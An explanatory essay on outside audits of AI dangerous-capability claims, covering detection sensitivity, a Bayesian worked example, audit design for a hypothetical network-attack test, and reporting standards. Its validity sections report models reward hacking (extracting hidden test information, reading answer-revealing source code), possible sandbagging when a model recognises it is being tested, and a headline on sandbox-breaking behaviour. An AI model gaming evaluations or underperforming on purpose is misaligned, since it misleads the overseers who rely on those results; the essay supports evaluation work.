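# What an outside audit can detect: sensitivity, second opinions and auditor competence in AI dangerous-capability evaluation

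## Capability claims, outside audits and the meaning of a negative result

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a major cyberattack. The companies that develop the most capable models run these tests before release and publish their conclusions, which outside organisations increasingly check. A negative result means that the outside auditor reports not finding the capability at a dangerous level. The value of that result depends on how likely the audit was to find the capability if the model had it, which readers cannot learn from the result alone.

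Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) gave an early statement of the idea in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what harm a model could do, from "alignment evaluations", which test whether it tends to use its abilities for harm. They intended both to inform decisions about training, release and security.

The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, describes its tests in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Some are sets of questions with automatic grading. Others give the model software tools and a task, such as retrieving a "flag" hidden on a target computer. The institute also has experts probe the model in open-ended sessions, and it runs studies that compare people working with the model against people working with existing tools such as internet search. Testing directly for the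 ability to cause a catastrophe would be dangerous, so all of these tests are proxies, and evaluators have to show that they are good ones.

### Thresholds and the claim to be below one

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's policy, or a law, calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first thresholds in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the accompanying policy paired each threshold with required safeguards, and the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. California, New York and the European Union later built on such frameworks in their laws.

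Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known kind of weapon. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new kind. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model at High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model at Critical also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI was rewriting that framework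 in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that the parties should agree on a threshold while they design the tests, because the threshold turns a measurement into a decision. A dispute about the threshold does much less damage at that stage than after the scores are in. However, Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet say in highly specific detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, so an auditor may have to judge how close a model is to a threshold that has not been precisely defined.

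Developers usually claim that a new model is below the next threshold. They have an interest in saying so, because crossing a threshold brings cost and delay. But the claim is often plausible, because new models come out frequently and many are modest steps beyond the last. In November 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.2 below its higher biological threshold, its higher tier for cyberattacks, and its threshold for automated AI research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the biological claim and rejected the one about research. One criterion for the research threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 refits of the calculation gave 2 or more. The day after the release, Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it had met the research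 threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models.

A developer can also make the weaker claim that it cannot rule out a capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in its forthcoming model Astra. A model is at the Critical level for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) declared GPT-6 Astra its first model at Critical. A developer that makes the weaker claim strengthens its safeguards without waiting for proof. If it instead says that a model is below the threshold, it is relying on evidence of absence,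 and the strength of that evidence depends on how well the capability was searched for.

### Testing a model and auditing a claim

When a developer tests its own model, it chooses the tasks, runs them and interprets the scores. In an outside evaluation, another organisation does the measuring. METR, a nonprofit that studies how much models can do on their own, tested Claude Fable 5 this way. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's June 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), described METR's results as consistent with Anthropic's view that the model was well below the company's human engineers at AI research.

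An outside audit checks whether the evidence supports the claim that the model is below the threshold. The auditor, an organisation that the developer neither owns nor governs, may run new tests, re-examine the developer's, or do both. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define auditing more strictly, as rigorous work that verifies a company's claims and also measures its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. By their definition, such auditing did not yet exist at the end of 2025.

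Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from later in 2026, shows how much these activities can differ. Anthropic ran its own tests, with human experts and with automatic grading, and concluded that the model was below the higher biological threshold. It gave outsiders a near-final checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to examine other risks, but disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological ones. The *Review of the CB risk determination* examined the published evidence and agreed that the model was probably below the threshold, but noted that the support was thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated test, the human participants had two to ten times the resources of the model, by the reviewers' estimate. The reviewers' agreement is some evidence for Anthropic's conclusion, but people who see only what a developer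 has published are badly placed to find what its tests missed.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the detection limit

Medical testing uses the terms sensitivity and specificity to describe this problem. Suppose 100 people with an infection take a swab test and 60 test positive. The test's sensitivity, the probability that an infected person tests positive, is 60%. The other 40 results are false negatives. Suppose 100 people without the infection take the same test and 90 test negative. Its specificity, the probability that an uninfected person tests negative, is 90%.

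The two figures combine into a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result in an infected person divided by its probability in an uninfected person. The swab is negative in 40% of infected people and 90% of uninfected people, so a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 divided by 0.9, or about 0.44. A ratio of 1 would mean the result gave no information. The closer a negative result's ratio is to zero, the stronger the evidence that the person is not infected.

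In chemistry, a method's detection limit is the smallest amount of a substance that it would detect with a stated probability, usually 95%. A laboratory that finds no lead in a water sample has shown only that the water contains less lead than its method can detect.

An audit's sensitivity is the probability that it reports a dangerous capability when the model has it. A false negative is a report of no dangerous capability for a model that is over the threshold. An audit can miss a capability because it used the wrong tasks, because the auditor gave the model poor tools or too little computing time, or because the model performed below its true ability. The AI Security Institute says its quick automated tests may produce false negatives, and that it has "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach the ceiling of what a well-motivated actor could get from a model. An audit's detection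 limit may be a level of skill or a rate of success. If a model completes an attack once in 1,000 attempts, an auditor who tries ten times has about a 1% chance of seeing it.

The sensitivity of an AI audit is harder to measure than that of a medical test. The maker of a swab test can try it on people whose infection other methods have confirmed. An auditor of AI models has few such reference cases, and may have none for the most dangerous capabilities.

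### A worked example

Suppose that before an audit, well-informed people think there is a 20% chance that a model is over the threshold. The audit has a specificity of 90%, and it comes back negative. What probability should they now give to the model being over the threshold?

Of 1,000 models in the same position, 200 would be over the threshold and 800 below it. The audit correctly passes 90% of the 800, which makes 720 true negatives. If its sensitivity is 60%, it catches 120 of the 200 dangerous models and passes the other 80. A model with a negative result therefore has an 80 in 800, or 10%, probability of being over the threshold. The general rule, Bayes' theorem, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Here the odds before the test were 200 to 800, or 0.25, and multiplying by 0.44 gives 0.11, which is again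 a probability of 10%.

| Sensitivity of the audit | Dangerous models passed, of 200 | Likelihood ratio of a negative result | Probability of being over the threshold after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 0.89 | 18% |
| 60% | 80 | 0.44 | 10% |
| 90% | 20 | 0.11 | 2.7% |

If the audit's sensitivity is 20%, a negative result lowers the probability that the model has the capability from 20% to 18%, a negligible change in practice. If its sensitivity is 90%, the same result cuts that probability by a factor of more than seven, yet the auditor's published finding would read the same in both cases.

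Specificity matters much less than sensitivity here. With sensitivity held at 60%, lowering specificity from 90% to 70% raises the final probability only from 10% to 12.5%. The starting estimate also matters a lot. If people had initially put the chance that the model was over the threshold at 50% instead of 20%, a negative result from the audit with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity would leave them at 31%, still above the 20% starting estimate.

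### What the reports leave out

Auditors rarely state the sensitivity of their audits, although it is the number a reader most needs. Often they and the developers do not publish enough for anyone to estimate it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with STREAM, a checklist of what such a report should disclose. OpenAI's report on o3 fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than 5 of 19 on any test, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 did no better than 11 of 23. Those figures cover only developers' reports on models from 2025, but Brundage and colleagues found the same gaps in outside work. Descriptions of method were often missing, and some developers did not name the evaluators they had used.

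Some auditors now disclose their working conditions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, reported that OpenAI gave it four business days with Astra instead of the agreed five. Under the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Readers can suspect from the short access that the evaluation's sensitivity was low, but they can't tell how low.

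Better reporting is possible, as work on a related problem shows. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes a statistical check for test runs in which a model has distorted its answers. The researchers set the threshold so that the check would flag 10% of 171 genuine models, which fixes its specificity at 90%. It then flagged 10 of 11 runs with targeted distortion and 2 of 11 with uniform distortion. These rates are rough because there were so few runs, but a reader can use them in the calculation above. A clean result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1 for targeted distortion and about 0.9 for uniform distortion. The same check can therefore be informative about one kind of failure and nearly useless for another, a difference that a single overall sensitivity would have hidden.

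### Who audits

NPR quotes an estimate that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide at the end of 2026. Governments run some of them, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nonprofits do much of the remaining work, among them METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which refuses any funding that depends on its results. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that the UK institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. Commercial firms are also entering the field. The consultancy Accenture has embedded evaluators at Anthropic, with access like an employee's. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes similar arrangements at OpenAI with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire,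 though these mostly concern how models behave and how the company monitors them. Demand is about to grow, since six large companies have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). However, Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit involves.

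People disagree about how much weight a negative result from an outside auditor deserves. Some consider it real evidence, though imperfect like any test result, and think decision-makers should lower their estimate of the danger when a competent, independent auditor has looked and found nothing. Others would give it almost no weight until the auditor has shown how often it finds a capability in models known to have it. A third group, including Brundage and colleagues, thinks tests of the model are too narrow a basis for trust and wants auditors to examine the developer's evidence, internal records and conduct as well.

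## How an audit of a capability claim is designed

An audit's chance of finding a dangerous capability depends on choices that the auditor mostly makes before the model attempts its first task. A mistake in those choices can cause the audit to miss a capability the model has, which lowers the audit's sensitivity, or to report one the model lacks, which lowers its specificity.

In a hypothetical audit, a developer says that its new model cannot complete a multi-stage network attack unaided, and asks an outside auditor to check. The auditor has 25 practice networks, each a group of virtual computers with no internet connection. On each network, the model starts with access to one machine and must get through eight stages to reach a target file.

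### Fixing the claim

The claim that a model cannot complete an attack unaided needs definitions of "cannot", "attack" and "unaided". Whether a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts "cannot" complete the attack depends on the definition. "Unaided" might exclude a person who picks the target, or only a person who steps in when the model gets stuck. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises outside evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to define what a test should measure before they run it and to state what it leaves out.

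The auditor and the developer agree to test the claim that, after one opening instruction and with no further human help, the model completes all eight stages of an attack in fewer than one attempt in ten on networks like a small company's. An audit can miss a capability if the claim is too narrow. If they had added "using only the tools that come with the model", a negative result might be correct, but readers would learn little from it about attackers who write their own tools. If the claim is so broad that any single stage counts as an attack, the audit will flag a model that could never complete all eight.

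They also need to agree on what kind of claim it is. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) distinguishes three kinds and matches each with a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and retries.

| Kind of claim | Harness it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation: what a model can do when the setup draws out its best performance | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would have | The model cannot complete the attack, even with good tools |
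| Controlled comparison: how models differ under the same conditions | One shared harness, or a standard set chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | The model is no better at the attack than its predecessor |
| Safeguard robustness: whether protections hold against someone trying to get round them | A setup that mounts the strongest credible attack on the safeguards, for a defined kind of attacker | The released model will not carry out the attack, even for an expert who tries to trick it |

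The developer in the example makes a claim about capability under strong elicitation. It might offer evidence that the new model scores no higher than the last one in a shared harness, but that evidence supports only a claim about how the two models compare in that harness. A standard harness can lack features that the new model needs in order to perform well, so both models could score poorly even if one of them is capable of much more.

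An auditor also decides early whether to repeat the developer's tests or run different ones. Replication is most helpful when a result is surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers. Repeating a test can expose mistakes in how the developer ran it. But an auditor who repeats a badly designed test will usually miss what the developer missed, so the auditor here brings its own networks.

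### Choosing the model version and its safeguards

A developer may send an auditor a different checkpoint from the one it releases, and early checkpoints are often less capable. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the paper that introduced the STREAM reporting checklist, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask evaluators to identify the exact version they tested and, if it differs from the released one, to estimate the difference in ability.

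Safeguards can also hide a capability. If the model refuses to begin a task, the auditor learns nothing about its skill, and an attacker who bypasses the refusal may get much further. Testing a version without safeguards avoids this problem, but the extra training that removes refusals can also damage the model's abilities. McCaslin and colleagues point out that one OpenAI model did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them. It is therefore safer to test both versions, as METR (2026) could when it examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

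A more ordinary problem is that the model may not be running properly. The company hosting it may have compressed it to save money, or a software error may garble its instructions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests trying a few tasks first and comparing the results with the developer's published scores. If the model usually reached stage five in the developer's tests on a similar network but keeps stopping at stage two in the audit, the auditor should look for a fault before continuing.

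Nearly all the mistakes at this step cause the audit to miss capabilities. The main exception is testing only a version without safeguards when the claim is about the product the public will use, which would overstate what ordinary users could do with it.

### Choosing the threat model and the tasks

A threat model describes who might misuse the AI model, how they would do it, and what they would need from it. In the example, the potential misuser is a small criminal group that can pay for computing but has no expert hackers. The auditor then needs proxy tasks, and the Frontier Model Forum lists several ways these can go wrong. A cybersecurity exercise may test skill at puzzles instead of the ability to attack real systems. Tasks may also be so easy that they give no useful warning, or so hard that even a dangerous model fails them.

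To test a claim that a model lacks a capability, it helps to use tasks somewhat easier than the real task. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented multiple-choice biology test on which novices with a science degree score 60%. Answering the questions is much easier than helping someone in a laboratory, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores higher may still lack that skill, so it needs further testing.

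The auditor leaves human defenders out of the practice networks. If the model fails when nobody is trying to stop it, it would probably also fail against a defended network. If it succeeds, the auditor has learned less, because defenders might have caught it. Leaving defenders out makes the test more sensitive but less specific, which is sensible when the auditor can follow up a positive result with harder tests.

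But an easy network can still be unrepresentative. If all 25 networks run similar software, and the model happens to handle that software badly, the audit could miss an ability that would show up elsewhere. Variety reduces this risk, as does some scepticism about automatic scoring, which encourages evaluators to favour tasks that a computer can mark. Reaching a target file is easy to score, but some of the things an attacker might want to do on a network are not.

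### Choosing the harness and the budget

The result of a long attack depends on the harness as well as the model. OpenAI notes that a model may finish a multi-step task in a harness that tracks its progress and retries failed actions, yet never finish it in a simpler one. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own practice networks when the harness used "compaction", which preserves the relevant parts of earlier work when a session grows too long for the model's context window. An auditor who left out compaction would have underestimated the model.

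A small compute budget has a similar effect, since success on cyber tasks often keeps rising with more compute. OpenAI says the report should call the result a lower bound if performance is still improving when the budget runs out.

Developers know a lot about getting good performance from their own models, and OpenAI now shares some of that knowledge. It asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its coding agent, and it gave METR a setup guide for the GPT-5.6 Sol audit. This guidance probably makes audits more sensitive. But the auditor is then relying on advice from the company it is auditing, and bad advice would hide a capability, so the auditor should also test the model in other harnesses.

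The opposite error is tuning too much. An auditor who keeps adjusting the prompts on the same networks may end up with prompts that work only on those networks, and the final score will be too high as a measure of the model's general ability. The International Network calls this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". Its rule of thumb is to divide the tasks into three separate sets: two to five for a first look, 70% to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final test. The auditor in the example uses two networks for the first look, 18 for tuning and five for the final test.

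METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a different balance. METR's staff choose and adjust the harness on a small development set of software tasks, then use a larger test set, with six runs of each task and about 1,000 runs in all. A larger final set helps an auditor looking for a dangerous capability because it gives the model more varied chances to succeed. A success during tuning also counts. If the model completes all eight stages on a tuning network without hints about that network, the auditor has seen the capability and should report it, whatever happens on the final five.

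### Setting the score and the decision rule

The auditor plans 30 runs, six on each of the five final networks. It could report the average number of stages completed, the best run, or the share of runs that reach the target file. These measures can give very different impressions, since a model might average three stages and still complete all eight once. McCaslin and colleagues argue that the highest score can deserve particular weight in dangerous-capability tests, because a single dangerous output may cause serious harm.

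The scoring software can undercount or overcount successes. If it recognises only the route the designers expected, it will mark a successful attack by another route as a failure. If it accepts any file with the right name, it may record successes that never happened. In the example, the software checks the contents of the target file and ignores the route.

Before the tests begin, the auditor writes down what each result will mean:

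- No complete attacks in 30 runs supports the developer's claim.
- One or two complete attacks make the result inconclusive, and the auditor runs more tests.
- Three or more complete attacks count against the claim.

As with the threshold, this has to be done before the scores are in. Otherwise, after two successes, the developer might say that those networks were unusually weak, which would hide a capability. An auditor eager to find something might count a run that ended at stage seven as a success, and so could report a capability that doesn't exist. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered those conditions with a credible outsider in advance. Without an inconclusive category, a result that should lead to more testing could easily be recorded as negative.

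### Checking whether the results are valid

Once the runs are finished, the auditor has to find out why the model succeeded or failed. OpenAI's playbook lists five hazards.

| Hazard | How it might appear in the network audit | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking: the model gets credit through a shortcut | The model copies the contents of the target file from the grading software | Invents a capability |
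| Refusals | The model stops at stage three because the task looks malicious | Hides a capability |
| Contamination: the model has seen the answer or can look it up | The model's training data included a published solution to one network | Invents a capability |
| Broken tasks | A crashed machine makes stage five impossible | Hides a capability, unless the fault exposes a shortcut |
| Sandbagging: the model deliberately underperforms | The model recognises the test and stops short of the target | Hides a capability |

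The International Network recommends reading the transcripts, especially those of failed and unusual runs. When there are too many to read, evaluators can use another AI model to search them, provided they check its findings against human judgements on a sample. Reading the failures is particularly important in an audit that may end in a negative result, because an auditor who examines only the successes will remove false ones but miss any capability hidden by the failures.

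Sandbagging may leave no obvious trace in a transcript. OpenAI cites a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might prevent its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly, which is reassuring, but it may have done so partly because it knew it was being tested. Its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples.

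An evaluation can also greatly overstate a model's capability, as METR's work on GPT-5.4 shows. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert working time, that the model would complete half the time. According to OpenAI, the model's raw success rate implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of those successes came from reward hacking, and correcting for them lowered the estimate to about six hours. The uncorrected estimate would have put the model over a hypothetical ten-hour capability threshold.

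That correction is harder to make when a model cheats a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested in its usual harness. Sometimes it used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests, and on one task it found source code that gave away the answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated such runs:

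| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement, and its set of tasks is unreliable above 16 hours. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but METR based it mainly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than on its own measurement.

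Counting a cheating attempt as a failure avoids overstating a model's capability but can understate it, because the model may have been able to do the task honestly. When there is time, it is better to close the loophole and run the task again. A network audit also needs a clear definition of cheating. Finding unexpected routes is part of an attacker's skill, so an unforeseen path through the practice network should count as a success, but reading the answer from the grading software should not.

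### Reporting the result

If the audit finds no complete attacks in 30 runs, the evidence shows only that this version of the model, in these harnesses and within this budget, did not complete an attack on five networks that had no human defenders. It does not show that the model "cannot complete a multi-stage network attack". OpenAI recommends that reports describe the claim, the tasks, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. It also suggests giving the expected cost of each success where possible, because a model that rarely succeeds may still be dangerous if attempts are cheap.

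STREAM covers similar topics in more detail, though only for benchmarks about chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the relevance of the test to a threat, its construction and scoring, elicitation, the model's performance, a human or other baseline for comparison, and the interpretation of the results. Some criteria apply only to certain tests, such as those with human graders. A report gets one point for meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it. Developers can withhold dangerous details without losing points if an independent organisation sees those details and vouches for them. However, STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for openly describing a bad test.

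Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, concentrate on the circumstances of the audit. They want auditors to explain their justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout, and to disclose six further things:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated and for what purpose
- how they did it
- what access, time, money and computing they had
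- how the developer selected and paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can seek corrections

Much of this was missing from the 20 reports they examined, which were by developers and outside evaluators and dated from 2023 to 2025. Only seven specified the auditors' access and resources. Three gave information about the evaluators' selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and even those tended to describe the people who took the tests for comparison with the model. None said what changes to the model would make the findings out of date.

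METR discloses more in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It says that it worked under a confidentiality agreement, that OpenAI had to approve the text, and that it did not change its conclusions as a result. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. This matters when reading a negative result, because a developer with such a right could stop an unfavourable finding from being published.

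### Whether the standards ask for sensitivity

None of STREAM's 28 criteria calls for an estimate of the test's sensitivity. The closest one covers which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. This is useful, but an evaluator can meet the criterion by explaining why a low score should rule out the capability, without showing how often a capable model would score low. STREAM also calls for confidence intervals, which show how much a score might vary if the evaluator repeated the test, but not whether a poor harness lowered every score. The principles and features of an audit card do not include sensitivity either, although a conscientious auditor might discuss it under limitations.

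More recent guidance from the International Network recommends "power analysis" where possible, a calculation of how many test items an evaluator needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. But the guidance does not cover how to interpret results or test AI agents, so it only partly helps an evaluator assess whether an AI can carry out a network attack.

That guidance builds on a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the draft as voluntary advice on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Separately, NIST has tested, on 22 models, a statistical method that often measures the uncertainty in benchmark scores more precisely. NIST has also outlined a general standard for testing AI, but does not expect it to prescribe particular methods.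 The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a specification for evaluating the quality of AI systems. According to the AI Standards Hub, it sets no exact metrics or thresholds because these vary from system to system.

The example shows why power analysis alone cannot estimate an audit's sensitivity. If the model completes the attack in exactly one attempt in ten, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in 30 runs is about 96%. That calculation assumes that everything else in the audit worked. Suppose that each of four other conditions had a 90% chance of being met: the auditor received a version of the model with its full abilities, the tasks suited those abilities, the harness and budget were adequate, and no refusal, broken task or deliberate underperformance went unnoticed. If these conditions are independent, and a failure in any one of them hides the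 capability completely, the audit's sensitivity is 0.96 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 63%. More runs could raise the 96% to nearly 100%, but the sensitivity would still not exceed 66%. The four figures of 90% are guesses, and the auditor can replace them with a measurement only by trying the audit on models that it knows can complete the attack.

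## The cases for and against relying on a negative result

Without a figure for an audit's sensitivity, readers must judge for themselves how far to trust a negative result. Those who count it as evidence, including many who run the tests, expect the auditor to have worked hard to draw out the model's abilities and to have stated the limits of the search. Sceptics think a search that finds nothing reveals little about what the model can do.

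### The case for counting a negative result

The Frontier Model Forum gives three reasons to bring in outside assessors. They can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests, reviewing the test design, or checking whether the conclusions follow from the results. They can use their own methods to see whether they reach the same conclusion. They can also add expertise that the developer lacks, for example in biological weapons.

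In the hypothetical network audit, repeating the developer's test might reveal a setting that ended runs too early. New practice networks might suit the model better than the developer's did. An experienced hacker who read the transcripts might see that a failed attack needed only a small correction. If none of these checks finds the capability, the model is less likely to have it than if nobody had looked. The Forum holds that confidence grows when independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods. How much confidence should grow depends on whether those methods could fail for the same reason, such as a poor harness that every party borrowed from the developer.

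The Forum's members are the companies whose models outsiders would assess, so they benefit when negative results count. Yet the Forum lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence as a common reasoning flaw, and its case for relying on negative results depends on the quality of the search.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work out in detail what a good search would involve. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Theirs is an argument that a model cannot add much to the risk of cyberattacks, even without safeguards.

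The argument by Goemans and colleagues starts from the easiest ways of causing harm. For example, a model might help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice", one level above a non-expert. If the model can't give that much help, it is unlikely to enable anything harder. The developer chooses proxy tasks, such as finding the vulnerable code in a file, and measures how non-experts and apprentices do on them with only an internet search. It then tests whether the model can lift a non-expert's performance to the apprentice's level. For new kinds of attack that nobody can test for in advance, the argument relies on monitoring after release and a plan for withdrawing the model. Withdrawal would not work for a model that anyone can download.

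The template also records "defeaters", which are reasons why a step in the argument might fail. For example, commercial pressure to release a model may lead evaluators to favour tasks that it does badly, or a government's hackers may have better data for training the model than the evaluators do. Goemans and colleagues offer, as one of their main remedies, a conservative threshold, set low enough that a model could do somewhat better in real use than in the tests and still not be dangerous. This is a strong point in their case because evaluators don't have to find the limit of a model's ability, although someone still has to estimate how much better the model might do.

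*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adds a more demanding condition. The model must fail the proxy tasks even after developers have trained it to do them, for instance on human demonstrations. A failure after that training is harder to attribute to clumsy prompts, but the argument then needs evidence that such training reliably brings out abilities the model has.

The British AI Security Institute says that an outside evaluator needs several things for a serious search: a version of the model without safety training, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, permission to train the model further, and regular discussions with the staff who know it best. The institute prepares its methods and a draft report before it gets access. It tests in tiers, starting with automated tests that take one to two weeks, including quality checks. Concerning or surprising results lead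 to manual work and, if necessary, to studies with experts and other human participants, which can take several weeks. This saves effort, but a false negative in the first tier could end the search too early. The institute calls it an open question how well the results of one tier can substitute for those of the next. In 2024 it also thought the science was too young for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe.

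A report by METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, shows a careful negative result in practice. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, and then looked for reasons why that figure might be far too low:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger computing budget | Modest gains beyond 5 million tokens (units of text) per attempt, out of 32 million allowed |
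| Two other harnesses | Both appeared to do worse than METR's own |
| Leaving out seven faulty tasks | Estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Counting cheating as success | Estimate rose to 3 hours 50 minutes |

METR was assessing the dangers of AI greatly speeding up AI research and of AI sustaining itself outside human control. It considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for either. The highest estimate in the table is about a fifth of that, so METR's conclusion would be wrong only if METR had made a much larger error than any it found.

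However, METR also relied on OpenAI's unverified assurances that the company had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. One of METR's own checks stopped being reassuring within months. Counting cheating as success added about an hour to the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but in June 2026 it raised the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol more than twentyfold. An auditor's good record with one model is therefore only a rough guide to how well the same tests will work on a later one.

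### What happens to thresholds if negative results never count

There is also a practical argument for accepting some negative results. If no evidence could place a model below a threshold, developers would have to treat every model as if it were above every threshold. The weakest model would need the same protection as the strongest, and the thresholds would no longer help developers decide how much protection a model needs.

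Some of that protection is more than any one company can provide. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it cited a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". A developer that had to assume that every model had dangerous capabilities would have to stop work or, more likely, abandon the policy.

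Anthropic has already faced a milder version of this problem, when its thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a long trial in a physical laboratory, which also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic adopted the stronger safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

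This argument shows that a threshold policy needs a credible way to reach a negative conclusion, but not that today's audits provide one. Developers can also take precautions without knowing whether a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic did here and as OpenAI did when it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. This is manageable while the next level of safeguards is feasible, but it becomes much harder at the highest thresholds, where a false negative would also do the most damage.

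### The case against: lower bounds and three assumptions

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. A model that completes a task has at least that much ability, but one that fails might still succeed with better tools, further training or a new way of using it. A model that has only some of the skills for an attack might also learn the others from material it reads during the task. Barnett and Thiergart know of no principled way to tell when an evaluator has found the best performance a model is capable of.

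Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. In the CyberSecEval 2 tests, it exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. When Google researchers gave it a better harness in a project called Naptime, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

According to Barnett and Thiergart, evaluating even an existing model requires strong assumptions about threat modelling, proxy tasks and elicitation. A negative result is only as reliable as the weakest of these assumptions. In an earlier paper, Barnett and Thiergart argued that any safety case should state the assumptions openly and give reasons for believing them.

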